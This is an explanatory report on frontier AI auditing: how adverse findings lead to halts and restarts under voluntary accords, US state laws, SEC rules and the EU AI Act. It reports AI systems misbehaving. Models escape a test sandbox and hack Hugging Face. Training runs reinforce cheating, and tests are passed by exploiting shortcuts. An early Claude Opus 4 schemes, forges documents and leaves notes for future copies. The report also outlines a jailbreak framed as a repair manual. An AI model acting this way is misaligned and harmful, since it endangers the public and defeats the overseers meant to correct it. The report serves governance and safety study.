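# After a frontier AI audit finds a system unsafe: enforcement, pauses and the decision to restart

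## What a frontier AI audit is and what a halt can mean

In a frontier AI audit, an outside party examines a company that builds the most capable artificial intelligence systems. The auditor checks the company's safety and security claims, its systems and its working practices, using non-public material. If the auditor concludes that something falls short of the standard applied, this is called an adverse finding. Someone then has to decide whether to stop anything, and what evidence would justify restarting it. Any such stop is a halt, whoever orders it, and a halt meant to be temporary is a pause.

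*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of the practice. It appeared in January alongside a new nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). In the paper, an auditor checks whether specific claims are true (verification), such as how much computing power went into training a model, and measures systems and practices against standards (evaluation), such as the developer's own policies, the law and good industry practice. Both jobs depend on deep access to confidential information. In the paper, "frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. The paper deals mainly with closed-weight models, whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) are not public.

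A claim can fail verification without anyone showing that a model is dangerous. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part on AI that automates research and development in a risk report from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR did not think this part adequately supported its conclusion, and then issued an updated review that anticipated changes to the text. Such a finding calls for better evidence or a better argument, but perhaps not a halt.

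Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct verdict on one component can mislead about the rest. A developer typically runs many models at once, including public products, previews for partners, research versions, and internal tools with wider permissions than its commercial products. An auditor might rightly conclude that the flagship product is well controlled but never see a riskier system that the same developer runs. A halt can fail in the same way if the developer stops the system that the auditor examined and leaves the riskier one running.

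### Audits, tests and compliance checks

In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a voluntary pledge to work with an independent "auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Auditors and evaluators provide rather different services.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR remote access to the final model and a "railfree" version, let METR read the model's raw reasoning, and updated its own answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR mainly produced a measurement, and such measurements can be badly off. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes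 an earlier METR test in which GPT-5.4 at first seemed able to complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of the successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

Safeguards are measures that prevent misuse or unwanted behaviour, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests, and testers examine them separately from the model's capabilities. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes a two-stage process. Assessors first check whether a model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability and, if it does, whether its safeguards work. Refusals can hide what a model is able to do, so testers measuring its maximum capability may need a version with the safeguards off, while those testing the safeguards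 need them on. The report explicitly excludes wider auditing and checks of regulatory compliance.

A compliance check compares a developer's conduct with a legal text. Illinois, for example, will require large developers to commission one every year from 2028. How much such a check reveals about safety depends on what the law requires. California requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, meaning a policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards or delays, but leaves much of the content to them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a complaint by a watchdog group, the Midas Project, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing. OpenAI disputes this and says it follows the law, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori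 legea AI* (2026). Whichever side is right, the presence or absence of these documents does not prove whether a model is safe.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits differ in depth, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much an outsider can rely on the result. The levels measure confidence in the audit's findings, so an auditor could conclude with a high level of assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

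An AAL-1 (limited assurance) audit takes a few weeks to a few months and looks at one system. The auditor queries several versions of the model remotely, can switch some safeguards on and off, reads a limited set of internal documents, and otherwise relies largely on what the company says. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An audit at this level can catch glaring gaps and capabilities that surface under standard tests, but not deliberate concealment. The paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. For that review, METR saw unredacted internal documents, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees.

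An AAL-2 audit, which gives moderate assurance, takes months or longer. The auditor sees some of the model's internals and training logs, interviews staff in several departments, repeats a sample of the company's tests, and checks that the audited model is the one customers get. The auditor can then make a statement about the company's conduct, for instance that it followed its release procedure for a given model. The audit can expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but the auditor still has to assume that the samples are representative and that nobody is lying.

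At AAL-3 (high assurance), the engagement lasts years and the auditor may examine any system, process or decision. With full access to the models and reliable records of computing use, the auditor can say that the company has conducted no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. The audit should uncover most concealment. But Brundage and colleagues think that a very sceptical party, expecting the company to exploit any opening, would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

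At AAL-4, very high assurance, several independent teams work continuously, inspect sites unannounced, and use tamper-evident logs and checks built into the hardware. They could tell whether a company is keeping to agreed restrictions even if it is trying hard to cheat. A treaty between states might need this kind of assurance.

The paper's cost estimates, which it calls very uncertain, range from $300,000–$600,000 for AAL-1 to several million dollars a year for the top two levels. In January 2026 it judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Access has deepened since then. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR researchers company computers, office space and internal tools on a par with those of its own risk-evaluation teams, but withheld customer data, legally privileged material and details of model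 architecture. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI promised four outside evaluators "deep access" the following month. Neither arrangement has an official AAL rating. Anthropic's looks well beyond AAL-1, but withholding architecture details seems to rule out AAL-3, which requires full visibility into the models.

A shallow audit may be good grounds for halting a system but poor grounds for ending the halt. One successful attack shows that a safeguard has failed, even if the auditor had only three weeks and remote access. Showing that no such attack exists takes far more time and access. However, a shallow capability test can also raise a false alarm, as the 13-hour estimate for GPT-5.4 did.

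### Four kinds of adverse finding

The remedy depends on whether an auditor finds a dangerous capability, a safeguard that fails, a model that acts without permission, or a developer that breaks its own rules.

A model can have a dangerous capability even if nothing has gone wrong. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, because of concern about cyberattacks. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, reported that the government would approve access customer by customer in the meantime. The worrying skill is part of the model itself and often part of what makes it useful, so the practical response is to control who may use the model and under what protections.

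A failed safeguard is a narrower problem, because the developer can often repair it without retraining the model. The developer may need to restrict the affected uses only until the repair holds up against new attacks. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that got past the model's cyber safeguards across many malicious requests.

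When a model acts without permission, holding back its release may achieve nothing. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of an offline test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). One of the models was not public. The urgent response is to stop the test and cut the connection, and then to find out why it happened. OpenAI promised more isolated test environments and tighter controls on its agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. But the cause may lie in earlier training, which a stronger test environment would not undo. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that OpenAI looked back at a training run behind the model at fault and saw elaborate cheating become more common as the run went on,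 and that training then reinforced the behaviour.

A developer can break its own rules without knowing it. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic's biological-weapon classifiers did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging. Besides restoring the filters, Anthropic searched the old transcripts, and its staff read the 62 high-risk ones that its own teams' activity and security exercises did not explain. They found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic also corrected its February rating of the risk its models had posed from "very low" to "low" and said that similar unknown problems were now more likely. The lapse gave outsiders less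 reason to trust the company's account of its models, even though the models were no more capable than before.

One event can support more than one of these findings. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November and called the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. Engineers would have most of the work to do if the problem is how such models behave, but better test environments would not be enough if the problem is how the company behaves.

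### What can be halted

Five things can stop, and a halt to one may leave the others running.

- A training run. The evaluator Apollo Research argues, in an essay that MINT Research summarise, that signs of covert disloyalty may appear midway through training and vanish from view before the final version, which is the one that outsiders usually test.
- Internal use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, judged that AI agents inside such companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments, though not very robust ones. Anthropic also has an internal system called Model 2, somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5, that it does not plan to release. A ban on releases would not touch it.
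- A planned release. This is probably the easiest halt, since few customers depend on the model yet.
- A public service. The developer can withdraw it altogether, or remove one tool, one group of users or one type of request. Businesses that have built on the service bear part of the cost.
- Distributed weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model, and can do so without the developer's safeguards. The developer can stop handing out copies and close any service it hosts itself, but every existing copy is in someone else's hands.

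### The actors and the seven steps

The developer trains the model, usually runs it, and can stop most activities faster than anyone else. The auditor investigates and reports, but normally has no power to stop anything. A regulator is a public body that applies rules to developers, and its powers depend on statute. Some public bodies mainly test models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has found problems that developers fixed before release. A court decides disputes and can order a party to act or to stop. Cloud providers rent out the computers on which many models train and run, and some also sell access to other companies' models. Customers can stop using a model or refuse to buy an unaudited one. Brundage expects insurers and investors to make similar demands, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls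 for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026).

Between the discovery of a problem and a return to normal there are seven steps:

1. Finding: the auditor concludes that something falls short, and states how confident that conclusion is.
2. Notice: the auditor tells those who need to know, starting with people who can act.
3. Decision: someone with authority chooses whether to halt, and what.
4. Halt: engineers stop the activity and check that it has really stopped.
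5. Repair: the developer deals with the cause, which may be a filter, a training method or a management practice.
6. Retest: a tester checks the repair, including against attacks and conditions that the developer did not prepare for.
7. Restart: someone with authority decides whether the developer has met the restart conditions, meaning what it had to show, and to whom, before resuming.

In practice, a system can fail a retest and need further repair, and in an emergency the halt may come before anyone has written down a finding. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that contractors were using its models without authorisation, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The Next Web reported that the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Unauthorised access had by then been possible for several weeks.

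## From the auditor's finding to a duty to act

An auditor who finds a problem first has to report how serious it is. A useful grade separates severity (how much harm could follow), confidence (how sure the auditor is) and urgency (how soon the harm could come), because a single label such as "critical" gives the developer little basis for choosing a response. For example, a developer might sensibly restrict a service within the hour over a grave finding that has only an even chance of being correct, but leave a certain but trivial one for the next update.

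### Grading a jailbreak

The most concrete grading scheme covers jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that developers had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks to deal with first and governments had no agreed standard for when to act. Anthropic was drafting a common scheme with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and proposed four criteria.

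An invented finding shows how they work. A public model refuses to attack industrial control systems, but complies when the user presents the job as part of a repair manual for a water-treatment plant. The auditor tries this ten times on each of six controllers from different manufacturers, and the model writes working attack code in 48 of the 60 attempts. The best freely available model never succeeds. Nobody has published the trick, and two specialists needed nine days to find it.

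| Criterion | Scores low if | Scores high if | The invented finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | It significantly speeds up even experts | High: the freely available model fails |
| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | One technique works for many targets or methods | Moderate: six controllers, but one kind of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try | Fairly high: four attempts in five succeed, though the attacker must still reach the controller |
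| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already known and available online | Low, for now |

Anthropic has not published a rule for combining the four scores, and the invented finding shows why one would be hard to write. Anthropic expects narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific harmful behaviour, to typically have low to moderate severity because they limit what an attacker can do. But an attacker who wants to poison a town's water needs only one behaviour, so averaging the four scores would understate the severity of this finding.

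The discoverability score could also go from low to high overnight if somebody posts the trick online, even though the model hasn't changed. The auditor should therefore date the grade and say what would change it.

The four criteria don't include confidence, so the auditor has to add it. Here the 60 attempts are good evidence that the bypass works. The evidence for a capability gain is weaker, because it depends on how hard the auditor tried to get the same code out of other models. That comparison mattered in June 2026, when Amazon researchers got Anthropic's newly released Claude Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, the same exploit task, and all eight could do it. So the bypass was real but, by Anthropic's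 account, the capability gain was close to zero. Anthropic had an obvious interest in a low score, and the US government had already restricted the model over the same report.

Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe class of jailbreak as soon as the severity is confirmed, but does not specify who would confirm it. Its example of this class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. The water-plant finding might not qualify, since nobody has used it yet. The criteria also do not fit other kinds of adverse finding. An auditor who discovers that a developer skipped its own release review has no capability gain to score, and would have to grade the lapse by what it could have let through.

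### When only the developer has to listen

Most outside testing takes place under contract, and the developer is free to disagree with the result. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in situations where deception would help the model reach a goal. The model schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying that version, internally or externally. Anthropic disclosed this advice in the model's system card, the technical report published with its release in May. According to the card, the early version forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-propagating worms, though these efforts would probably not have worked.

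Anthropic replied in the same document, accepting that Apollo's results largely matched its own observations of the early version. It attributed the behaviour mainly to that version's excessive deference to instructions given at the start of a task, a fault Anthropic had since worked on. It also called most of the test scenarios contrived, and judged that the final model behaved about as well in this respect as other models already in use. It concluded that there was no major new risk and released the final model.

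Apollo's advice concerned a version of the model that Anthropic never released, so Anthropic did not strictly overrule it. The repair may well have worked, but Anthropic decided on its own that it had, and the evidence it gave for the final model came from its own testing. It had no obligation to consult Apollo again or get a second opinion elsewhere. The public knows of the disagreement only because Anthropic chose to publish it.

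### The Illinois audit, step by step

Illinois is the first US state to require such outside checks by law. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026, and both Anthropic and OpenAI backed it (Malackowski and Malackowski, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, 2026). The audit rule in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A model trained with less computing power falls outside the definition, however capable it is.

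The yearly audit, which starts on January 1, 2028, covers compliance with Section 10 of the Act. This section requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It also forbids materially false statements about such risks. "Catastrophic" means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The auditor has to say whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviation, and assess the company's internal controls. The audit doesn't require anyone to judge whether the models are safe, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

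Under the Act's independence rules, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must have shown competence, including experience with people who know frontier safety, and must list any conflicts of interest in the report. The developer still chooses its auditor, and the Act does not limit how many years it may keep the same firm.

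The auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. But the developer may require the auditor to read it on the premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

The finished report then goes to the developer, which has 30 days to post a summary and a redacted copy on its website and to send the redacted copy to the state attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow. The law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points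 out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The legislature seems to have expected officials to obtain some unredacted reports, because the Act exempts any in their possession from public-records requests, but the Act sets out no way for them to do so. The passages most likely to be missing from the redacted copy are those that would help officials judge how urgent a finding is.

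The auditor has no duty to alert the state directly, even about an emergency. The Act's whistleblower protections cover only employees of the developer who work on the risk of serious incidents. An auditor might be able to report an incident to the state through the channel open to the public, but the developer may have required confidentiality as a condition of access.

The attorney general can sue a large developer for the conduct behind a bad report, such as breaking its own framework, making false statements or failing to publish a required document. The report is not in itself an offence. A court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act.

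No clause requires anyone to stop a model after a bad audit. The auditor may recommend improvements to the developer's policies, but the developer has no deadline for carrying them out. A large developer is barred from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois only if it fails to file a disclosure statement or pay a fee. The specified penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

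A developer's own framework could still create a duty to halt. If a company has promised in its framework to withhold any model above a certain danger threshold, releasing one would violate the Act. However, the company can amend its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Removing the promise would not excuse an earlier breach, but it would end the obligation from then on. So the Act gives developers some reason to promise less in the first place.

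The water-plant jailbreak might not appear in the Illinois audit. An auditor would have to connect it to something in the framework, such as a commitment to test safeguards against expert attackers before release. If the developer had run those tests but missed the jailbreak, it might still have complied with that commitment.

NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, objected that the bill required audits to generally accepted standards when the necessary profession and infrastructure did not exist. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by Latham & Watkins, a law firm that advises developers, warns that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. This shortage is a good reason to expect superficial audits in 2028, but a weaker argument against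 the mandate, since few firms will train auditors if developers are not required to buy audits.

### Incident reports in three states

Illinois, California and New York also require developers to report a "critical safety incident", and these duties run much faster than an annual audit. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, when the Illinois reporting duty does too. Latham & Watkins compare the deadlines and penalties:

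| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if the risk is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Mandatory outside audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

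In Illinois the 72 hours begin when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The first report can be brief, giving the date, why the event qualifies, and a short description. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

An auditor's finding will rarely trigger either deadline. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) lists the four kinds of event that do. Tampering with a model's weights or stealing them counts only if someone dies or is hurt, and the same applies to losing control of a model. The third kind is harm that a catastrophic risk has already caused. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Such deception counts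 even if no one is hurt, but not if it surfaces during an evaluation designed to provoke it.

That exception makes sense for routine research, because developers would otherwise have to report every successful deception test. It also means Apollo's results on the early Claude Opus 4 would probably not have been reportable, since Apollo had set out to elicit scheming. The water-plant jailbreak would not count either until somebody used it to cause a disaster. The OpenAI agents that broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are harder to classify. Their test measured cyber skills and was not meant to provoke deception, so the incident could arguably qualify if the agents deceived OpenAI itself and the risk was great enough.

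Even where a duty to report exists, it requires nothing beyond the report. The Illinois agency and attorney general must review what developers send them and may pass it on to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The incident-reporting section gives them no power to order a halt.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary one-page accord with President Trump on what the administration now calls "super intelligence". According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, each company pledges to set up four layers of control: it will monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the auditors' reports and make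 sure problems get fixed.

The accord's board committee improves on the Illinois Act in one respect. The Act does not specify who inside the company must read a bad report, whereas the accord assigns that duty to people who can give orders to management. If the committee works as described, findings will reach people above the chief executive, who will no longer have the final say on how to respond.

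But nobody can compel the committee to do its work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalties and no agency supervises it. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) adds that the accord does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. A company is therefore free to pick an undemanding auditor, agree on a narrow assignment and announce a clean result.

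The administration has since added some dates. After a meeting on December 3, the White House said that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Their board committees will "aim" to meet by the January date. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a federal task force must also report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation in early October. These dates will make it easy to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but the company has no deadline for acting on the auditor's findings.

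### How often nothing stops a harmful system

The accord does not provide for a halt, which is not unusual. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, found no stop provision in the accord and binding ones in only seven of the forty laws, standards and company policies he examined. He also studied what happens in practice when an AI system does harm.

Perez used the AI Incident Database for this, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He took 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026 and set 80 aside to develop his classification rules. Two language models from competing companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then classified the other 1,400 without access to each other's answers. Perez resolved their disagreements by a procedure fixed in advance, and judged the hard cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental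 to the harm, which left 1,213.

In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. Taking a product away after the harm is complete does not count as a stop. When a security robot hit a small child in a Californian shopping mall in 2016, the mall docked its robots within days, but Perez still counts the case as one without a stop. An automatic cutoff stopped only 32 of the 241 systems that were stopped. Companies, agencies, courts and infrastructure providers stopped the rest.

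Perez then examined why nothing stopped the system in the 972 cases. In 340 of them, somebody could have stopped it but did not. In the other 632, a stop would have been possible, but something necessary was missing. This was legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and technology in 126. Lack of authority therefore accounts for 80% of those 632 cases and a little over half of all 972.

The pattern reverses, however, for the systems that concern frontier auditors. Authority was the missing element in only 5 of 35 cases involving agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision, and in 13 of 64 cases involving physical harms. These numbers are small, and most of the agentic cases with a technical gap involved vehicles and robots; only six involved software agents. The figures are a reason to doubt that new legal powers would be enough, but they are poor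 evidence about what it would take to stop a large language model that is running in a developer's own data centre.

The reported split between legal and technical gaps also depends heavily on one classification rule. Perez counted harm from deepfakes and similar content on platforms as a legal gap, even though he noted in his own rules that platforms cannot reliably screen such content in advance. A reader who gives more weight to that technical obstacle would reclassify many of those cases as technical gaps. The two language models agreed only about 60% of the time on whether a stop was feasible, and there is no agreement figure for the finer choice between legal and technical gaps. The database also leans towards visible failures, because a system that someone quietly switches off in time may never make the news.

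The finding that most harmful systems in the database kept running looks fairly solid. Perez did not record whether anyone had audited the systems beforehand, so his figures cannot be used to work out how often people ignore an auditor's warning. The closest evidence is the 340 cases in which someone had the means and authority to stop a system but did not use them. More power would not obviously have helped in those cases, but a duty to act by a set date might have.

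### Two laws that force the next step

US securities law has contained such a duty since 1995. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act applies when a public company's auditor comes across signs of an illegal act. The auditor must first work out whether one is likely to have occurred and, unless the matter is clearly inconsequential, inform management and make sure the board's audit committee knows.

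The auditor has a further duty if management and the board then fail to remedy the illegal act. This duty applies when the act has a material effect on the financial statements and the failure to remedy it would justify a non-standard audit report or the auditor's resignation. The auditor must report these conclusions directly to the full board. The company then has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, and give the auditor a copy of the notice. If the copy does not arrive in time, the auditor must resign or send the report to the SEC within one more business day. An auditor who resigns must still send the report to the SEC.

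The design is clever because the company cannot suppress the report by doing nothing. The law also shields the auditor from private lawsuits over what the report to the SEC contains. But the reporting process starts only once the auditor has reached several awkward conclusions about a paying client, so an auditor who stops short of them never has to report. Section 10A also doesn't stop the company's business. The SEC receives the information and decides what to do. A version for AI would need a different trigger, since the water-plant jailbreak is dangerous but isn't illegal and doesn't affect the developer's accounts.

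The European Union's Digital Services Act puts the pressure on the audited company instead. Article 37 requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year. Its independence rules are stricter than Illinois's. An auditing firm may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the auditor must also recommend measures and a timetable for carrying them out.

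The platform then has one month to adopt an implementation report. If it does not carry out the recommendations, it must explain why and describe what it is doing instead. Platforms may redact the published versions, but they must give the complete reports to the European Commission and the national regulator. Illinois does not require this of developers.

The first reports appeared in late 2024, and several platforms received negative opinions. Under the Commission's auditing rules, a negative conclusion on a single obligation makes the whole opinion negative, so a negative opinion is a poor guide to how serious the problems were. The platforms responded with implementation reports and stayed online. In December 2025 the Commission imposed its first fine under the Act, €120 million against the social network X, but the case came from an investigation opened in December 2023, before the auditors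 had finished their first round. The fine is therefore weak evidence that a negative audit leads to a penalty. The audits did result in platforms answering each recommendation in writing within a fixed time, and the regulator could read those answers in full.

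## Public authorities that can order a halt

If a developer will not stop a dangerous model, someone else needs the legal power to stop it. Perez searched for such powers in forty documents whose main purpose is to govern AI, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. He left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that only forbid a type of output. He does not claim that his list is complete, and it omits the Illinois Act.

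A document passed his test if it gave a public authority the power to order a halt, or required a company to carry one out or build in a way to do so. Suspending a single user did not count, because the system keeps running for everyone else. The seven that passed are the European Union's AI Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, two South Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules and one Californian law.

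The figure of seven out of forty understates how common stopping powers are. Thirteen of the forty are largely overlapping US state laws on companion chatbots, and another twelve are international documents, technical standards or company policies, most of them non-binding. Of the remaining fifteen, six of the seven from Europe and Asia include stopping powers, compared with one of the eight from the United States. The gap in stopping powers is therefore mainly American, although Perez notes that Britain, Canada, India and several other countries had no binding AI statute as of July 2026.

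California's AI Transparency Act, the one American law that passed, would not help with a dangerous model. It requires a provider to revoke a business customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer alters the licensed system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made, but the system keeps running for every other customer.

Of the seven laws, the EU's, Vietnam's and the older of South Korea's two cover a system that is already running. The other four stop a service or someone's use of it. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act is the only binding provision in the survey that applies to a general-purpose model, the kind that underlies ChatGPT or Claude.

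### The EU's route to a general-purpose model

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's powers to inspect models, restrict them and fine their developers took effect on August 2, 2026. Until then, the Commission depended on developers' goodwill. It met Anthropic several times that spring but could not get access to the company's Mythos model, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026).

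The European Commission's official text sets out the route to a halt in four articles, which cover alerts (Article 90), requests for information (Article 91), evaluations (Article 92) and measures (Article 93). The water-plant jailbreak from the previous section can serve as a test case.

An alert comes from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, described in the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The panel needs only a reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires more than half the members to agree, which means at least 31 if every seat is filled. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons, and may include information the panel collected itself. This is probably the best route for an outside auditor, who could send the panel the 60 test results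 from the water-plant case if the contract with the developer allows it. The Commission may act on an alert but doesn't have to, and it can also act without one.

The Commission can request information from a developer without evidence of danger. It can ask for the documents that the AI Act requires developers to draw up, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. It must state the purpose of the request and set a deadline, and it can fine a developer for a false or incomplete answer. The Commission could obtain an unpublished audit report this way if its staff knew to ask for it.

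The AI Office may evaluate the model when the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance, or when the Office is investigating a systemic risk, the AI Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. It must first consult a board of member states' representatives. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a procedural regulation from July, sets out the details. The Commission can demand the same access the developer's employees have, including to the model's weights and the servers it runs on, and can make the developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. This could go further than the access Anthropic gave METR in October.

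The Commission may appoint independent experts for the evaluation, so an auditor could take part officially. It must consider any contract the expert has had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, though such a contract does not automatically disqualify anyone. METR and Apollo have both tested models for developers, so a developer that feared their verdict could object, which may make the people with the most relevant experience the hardest to appoint.

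Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer under the AI Act. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. In the water-plant case, the developer might promise a better classifier. Article 93 sets no deadline for these talks and does not require the Commission to let the auditor who found the problem test the fix.

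The Commission can then request that the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Oddly, the Commission needs an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" to request measures that merely reduce a systemic risk, but it can request a withdrawal or recall if it finds this "necessary and appropriate". In practice, it would probably have to convince a court that a recall was proportionate, which would be difficult without an evaluation.

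The AI Act calls this a request, but Perez explains that under Article 101 a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, so a developer willing to risk the fine could keep a model available for weeks.

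The procedural regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach. This would suit the water-plant case much better than a long evaluation, but the Commission would still have to identify a rule that the developer had apparently broken. Articles 90 to 93 don't mention interim measures, and a developer might well argue in court that the Commission cannot give itself this power in a procedural regulation.

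The power to withdraw or recall a model is also limited, because it covers only the model's presence on the EU market. It would not have stopped the internal OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and it would not stop a training run. A developer that withdrew a model from Europe could also keep selling it elsewhere.

### Products built on a model

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, the products that people use. National regulators called market surveillance authorities enforce most of these rules. The strictest apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or control safety functions in machines.

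Under Article 79, when a system presents a risk and breaks the rules, the authority must tell the operator to fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the operator does not, the authority must restrict or ban the system, or have it withdrawn or recalled. Article 82 requires the authority to make the operator remove the risk when a high-risk system follows every rule but is still dangerous. Under Article 83, formal faults such as missing technical documents can also lead to a ban or recall if they persist. When a national measure against a non-compliant system proves justified, every other member state must also act against the system.

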